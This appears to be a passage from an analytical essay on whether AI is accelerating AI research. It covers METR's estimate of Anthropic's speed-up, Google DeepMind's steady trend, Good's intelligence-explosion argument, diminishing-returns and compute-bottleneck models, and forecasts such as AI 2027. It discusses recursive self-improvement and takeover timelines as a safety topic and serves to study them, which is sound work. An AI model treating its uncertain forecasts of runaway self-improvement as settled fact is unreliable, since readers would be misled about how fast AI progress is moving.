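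The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Capability also has no natural unit. Suppose models solve 20% of a set of tasks one year, 40% the next and 80% the year after. If the tasks are evenly spread in difficulty, the rate of progress has doubled. But if many of the tasks are about equally hard, models that improve at a constant rate will start solving them almost all at once. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such assumptions, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore cannot rule out a small acceleration.

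The lower figure of 1.4 also has more than one possible explanation. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. Some of that increase could be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

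Readers cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Full access would still have left some doubt, since METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published data make some acceleration likely, but anyone who accepts a figure close to 2 is partly trusting METR's judgment.

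### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas.

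A steeper trend in capabilities does not by itself show that AI is doing the research, because new training methods can also speed up progress, whoever invents them. Epoch AI found that capabilities across the industry had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

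Combining METR's two central figures gives a rough estimate of AI R&D acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.18 times the old one. Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI (1.9 / 1.18). The true factor could be higher, because AI was already helping during the earlier period.

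The difference between these two comparisons matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

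In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The private version of the report gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

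In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has reasons to overstate the acceleration, because rapid progress appeals to investors, and to understate it, because crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny.

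Cotra also used METR's estimate to work out how much help researchers must be getting. Suppose half of past progress came from better methods and half from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grows no faster than before, labour has to become nine (3²) times as productive.

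Cotra's range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten by now because the easiest ideas have gone. That is close to the factor of 12 in the Slack polls, but agreement with such loose evidence adds little support. It is also far above Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, which is based on code written in the spring. Part of the gap may be a real increase since then, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 and may have kept rising. AI may also account for less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or the formulas may be too simple.

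The speed-up, whatever its size, still comes mainly from people working with AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life" in that direction.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

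A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

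In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Part of the conflict comes from the term "recursive self-improvement". According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu was describing AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors, and did not claim that the process runs by itself. Such help is compatible with people being involved in 88% of code changes. It does not show that each model makes the company better at producing the next, which the stricter sense of the term requires.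 The number of releases does not measure capability either, since the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth.

AI can also contribute a lot to progress without making the trend accelerate. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI, Google DeepMind's progress would have slowed to 70% of its old pace. If AI restores the old pace, the index keeps rising steadily, even though progress is about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. It is unknown whether this happened. The October report came with measurements, so it is better evidence about the pace of progress than a general remark in an interview.

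The results for Google DeepMind and Anthropic can also both be right, because AI may help the two companies to different degrees. *My picture of the present in AI* offers an informed guess that the speed-up in engineering is highest at Anthropic, lower at OpenAI and lowest at Google DeepMind. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used their own index, and METR's results for Anthropic show how much the choice of analysis matters. An outside group would have to apply the same analysis to both companies, including their unreleased models, before anyone could say how much their speed-ups differ.

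Even that would not isolate the effect of AI. An experiment could come closer by adapting the matched comparison that Han and colleagues propose for self-improving learners. A company would randomly assign small research projects to teams using either its newest model or last year's, and give every team the same time and computing power. Researchers who refuse to work without AI might accept an older model. If the teams with the newest model found larger improvements, that would be direct evidence that better models help the company improve its models. Small projects could not test for effects on large training runs or on the choice of research direction.

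## Forecasts of accelerating AI research

Whether AI's speed-up of research keeps growing depends on whether AI's ability to find improvements increases faster than the difficulty of finding those that remain. Measuring the speed-up today is not enough to predict this.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the original case for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument runs roughly as follows:

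1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It is a better designer than they are, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine would be a better designer still, so it could design an even better one, and so on. *This step assumes that each better designer finds the next improvement no harder.*
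5. Machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that self-improvement might not lead to the intelligence explosion Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because ideas can become harder to find and other inputs can run short. Suppose each machine works 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but each improvement takes twice as much work as the last. If the first improvement takes a year, the second takes 1.33 years and the third 1.78, so progress slows even though the machines keep getting faster.

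The assumption in step 4 is also stronger than Good needed. If each improvement took only 20% more work, the second would take 0.8 years and the third 0.64. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly explains that research in general can accelerate in calendar time, even as each advance takes more work, if more people work in parallel and build on shared results.

### A model of diminishing returns

Economists describe this balance with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

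growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, which we can measure by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given quality. R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 29% each time A doubles. AI companies have avoided such a slowdown partly by hiring more researchers. If AI did all the research, and software twice as good supplied twice as much effort, R would grow in proportion to A, and the growth rate would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress would then speed up only if λ were greater than β.

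With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. After ten doublings, the software improves twice as fast as it did at the start. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), a decrease of about 13%, and after ten doublings the rate falls to a quarter of its starting value. The two cases would be hard to tell apart after a single doubling. METR's estimates of the recent change at Anthropic, for example, differed from one another by far more than the two cases do at that point.

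### Estimates from past progress

Whether progress speeds up depends only on the ratio λ/β, so forecasters do not need to measure λ and β separately. If software has improved at a steady rate, the ratio equals software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. For example, if software doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, the ratio would be 2, and fully automated research would accelerate.

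Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected estimates of this ratio, which they call r. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, they wanted to know whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
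| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision is probably the most relevant field in the table, but its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not show whether the true value is above or below 1. The measures of effort are also rough. Epoch AI counted people who published papers, while the last estimate relies on the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees.

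Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in current AI software is between 1 and 4. They raised the estimates because the data leave out gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning, as well as new abilities that no amount of compute would have given older systems. They think each omission could double r, but these adjustments are mostly based on judgment.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a ratio of 1, exactly on the threshold, by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1.

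The value of r matters a great deal if it is far from 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 12 weeks, but r would have to fall as the software approached the limits of the hardware, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

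With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even so, the software would become about 30 times better in just under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined. Progress that "fizzles" could therefore still bring very large changes within a year.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

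These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also examine whether today's partial help could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff or computing. Their calculation has three links:

- **From effort to software:** 1% more research effort leads in the long run to about 1% better software.
- **From software to capability:** 1% better software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
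- **From capability to effort:** a higher score makes research more productive, by an unknown amount.

For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points has to add more than 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point raises engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at first, and that by 2026 it had made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

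The fourfold gain is probably too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6, which would make the gain only about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast, but with sharply diminishing returns, and thinks better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace.

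However, a recent increase may not show in an average over 16 points. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, released soon afterwards. If Mythos scored less than about 4.5 points above Opus 4.6, the doubling between the two models would exceed the threshold. This would be weak evidence because it relies on informal surveys, but a low average since 2025 does not rule out that the loop is strong enough now.

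The first link is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If software progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They do not find the evidence for any particular obstacle overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view seems fair given how uncertain the numbers are.

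### Work that AI does not speed up

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A 100-day project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI made that 80% instantaneous, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 5.

Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra calculated that doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Linch (2026) makes the same point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* with the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists would not have built the bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

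If β is greater than λ, AI could speed up research tenfold today and progress could still get slower and slower later. Linch's further conclusion that a runaway acceleration has already begun therefore does not follow.

A bottleneck becomes less severe if more people can work on it. Eth and Davidson note that once AI does 95% of research tasks, human researchers can focus on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort. The extra effort speeds up tasks such as choosing a research question, but it doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

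Bottlenecks can also occur within the software if AI can improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops once AI has made most of the improvements it can. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures.

An acceleration might also remain narrow. AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms while improving more slowly at less well-defined work, such as running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. But they add that a narrow system might discover something that would help with all kinds of work, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

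### Do better ideas need more chips?

The biggest dispute about bottlenecks concerns computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other research runs used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of released models used 10%. If AI suddenly supplied 100 times as much research labour, the supply of chips would not grow 100-fold with it.

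The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, 100 times as much labour with the same computing has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 30 times as much |

In the first case, more labour could at most double output, while in the other two it could raise output without limit. The formula Kwa used to convert researchers' output into the pace of research assumes an elasticity of 1.

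Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company uses much more labour per chip when labour becomes cheaper relative to chips, it can probably replace one with the other. But Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

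Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a shortage of chips might not stop progress. With better software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early and get more out of each result. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

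Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. Much of the progress may therefore have depended on ever larger training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms don't help until a company has enough computing power to use them, and progress stops soon after computing power stops growing.

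The same data have another possible explanation. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different methods. Researchers cannot easily separate these explanations using past data, because computing power grew throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could do more to settle the dispute, in which a company randomly assigns different amounts of labour and computing to its research teams. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. The managers' answers could contain the same errors as other self-reports but would be better than outsiders' guesses.

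Training time could also limit progress, because a new model can take months to train and the next training run cannot start until it is finished. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took 90% as long, they would fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, but efficiency gains used to shorten runs cannot also be used to make models more capable.

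Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the fixed supply of chips. They give a probability of 30% to 60% that fully automated research would lead to a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened. Because the range for r extends well below and well above the threshold of 1, a probability near 50% mostly reflects how little is known about r.

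In practice, hardware would probably not stay constant. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Eth and Davidson think this makes an explosion more likely. But the money, electricity and political support for more chips could run out. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

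### Putting dates on it

The best-known forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In early 2027 in the scenario, a fictional company builds AI that codes better than any person. Many copies of it then speed up the company's research, and superintelligent AI arrives around the end of that year.

The forecast relied heavily on METR's time horizon. The forecasters extended the trend to the point where AI could take over programming, then estimated how much this would speed up research. Their group, the AI Futures Project, now defines the programming milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

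In 2026, the group shortened its estimates of the horizon's current doubling time because of a new version of METR's measure and results from newer models. Kokotajlo's median fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. If the milestone required a horizon 64 times as long, or six doublings, it would be 33 months away under the old estimate, 24 under Kokotajlo's new estimate and 27 under Lifland's.

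These revisions move the forecast earlier, but not as early as the original scenario. Todd wrote in spring 2026 that the group's default model, with Kokotajlo's median settings, gave a takeoff date about two years away, around spring 2028. The dates also depend on how fast the horizon grows after AI learns to complete week-long tasks. Many forecasters expect growth to speed up further, because the same skills in planning and correcting errors should also work on longer tasks. A reader of Todd's article objected that junior programmers who can handle several weeks' work do not automatically become good at planning a project that takes years.

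Other forecasts concern different events, so we cannot compare their probabilities directly. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast concerns automation, which could happen without tripling the pace of progress.

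In its November 2026 *Technical primer*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI research that needs no human intervention. By this definition, a company could achieve recursive self-improvement and still see each advance take longer than the last. The primer's opening gives no date for recursive self-improvement. AISI warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure new abilities and test safeguards, but it also thinks progress could slow down.

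### Sceptics and the missing "self"

Few sceptics deny that AI helps to improve AI. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that coding assistants are transforming research jobs and predicts at least a year of rapid progress. But he disputes that this must lead to a fast takeoff in which language models keep accelerating progress on their own.

Naam also argued, in September 2026, that the data showed no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. That estimate weakens the claim that nothing has changed, but a single increase is not a runaway process, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

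Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that companies train models on problems with automatically checkable answers, then measure them on similar problems. High scores are therefore evidence of skill at such problems, but may be weak evidence of the other skills that research requires. Salvaggio cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents completed the engineering but did not rethink their failing ideas.

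He also argues that many copies of one model are not a substitute for a varied group of researchers. Because the copies share their training, they may settle on the same ideas, much as a microphone placed near its own speaker amplifies a sound into noise. The comparison fits AI research less well than it fits a model that trains only on its own unchecked output, because experiments bring in new information. But experiments can test only the ideas that someone proposes, so a lack of variety would still slow progress.

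Salvaggio's broadest question is what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. In an AI company, people, agents, automated tests and data centres together produce each new model, rather than a single program rewriting itself. Much of what improves from one generation to the next is outside the old model.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that Good's feedback process can be spread across many people and machines, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. This is a good reply to the claim that recursive improvement requires one AI to rewrite itself. The paper adds that greater use of AI does not show that such a process is under way, and that improving one component need not improve the whole system's ability to do research.

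The forecast depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose a company uses revenue from its latest model to double its supply of chips, and its next model improves twice as fast. The system has sped up its own improvement if it includes the whole company, but if it is only the software, the extra speed came from outside. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by specifying which inputs stay fixed. Their 15% threshold assumes constant staff and computing, while another version of their model lets revenue pay for more chips and data. The loop could therefore sustain itself in the second version even if it failed to in the first.
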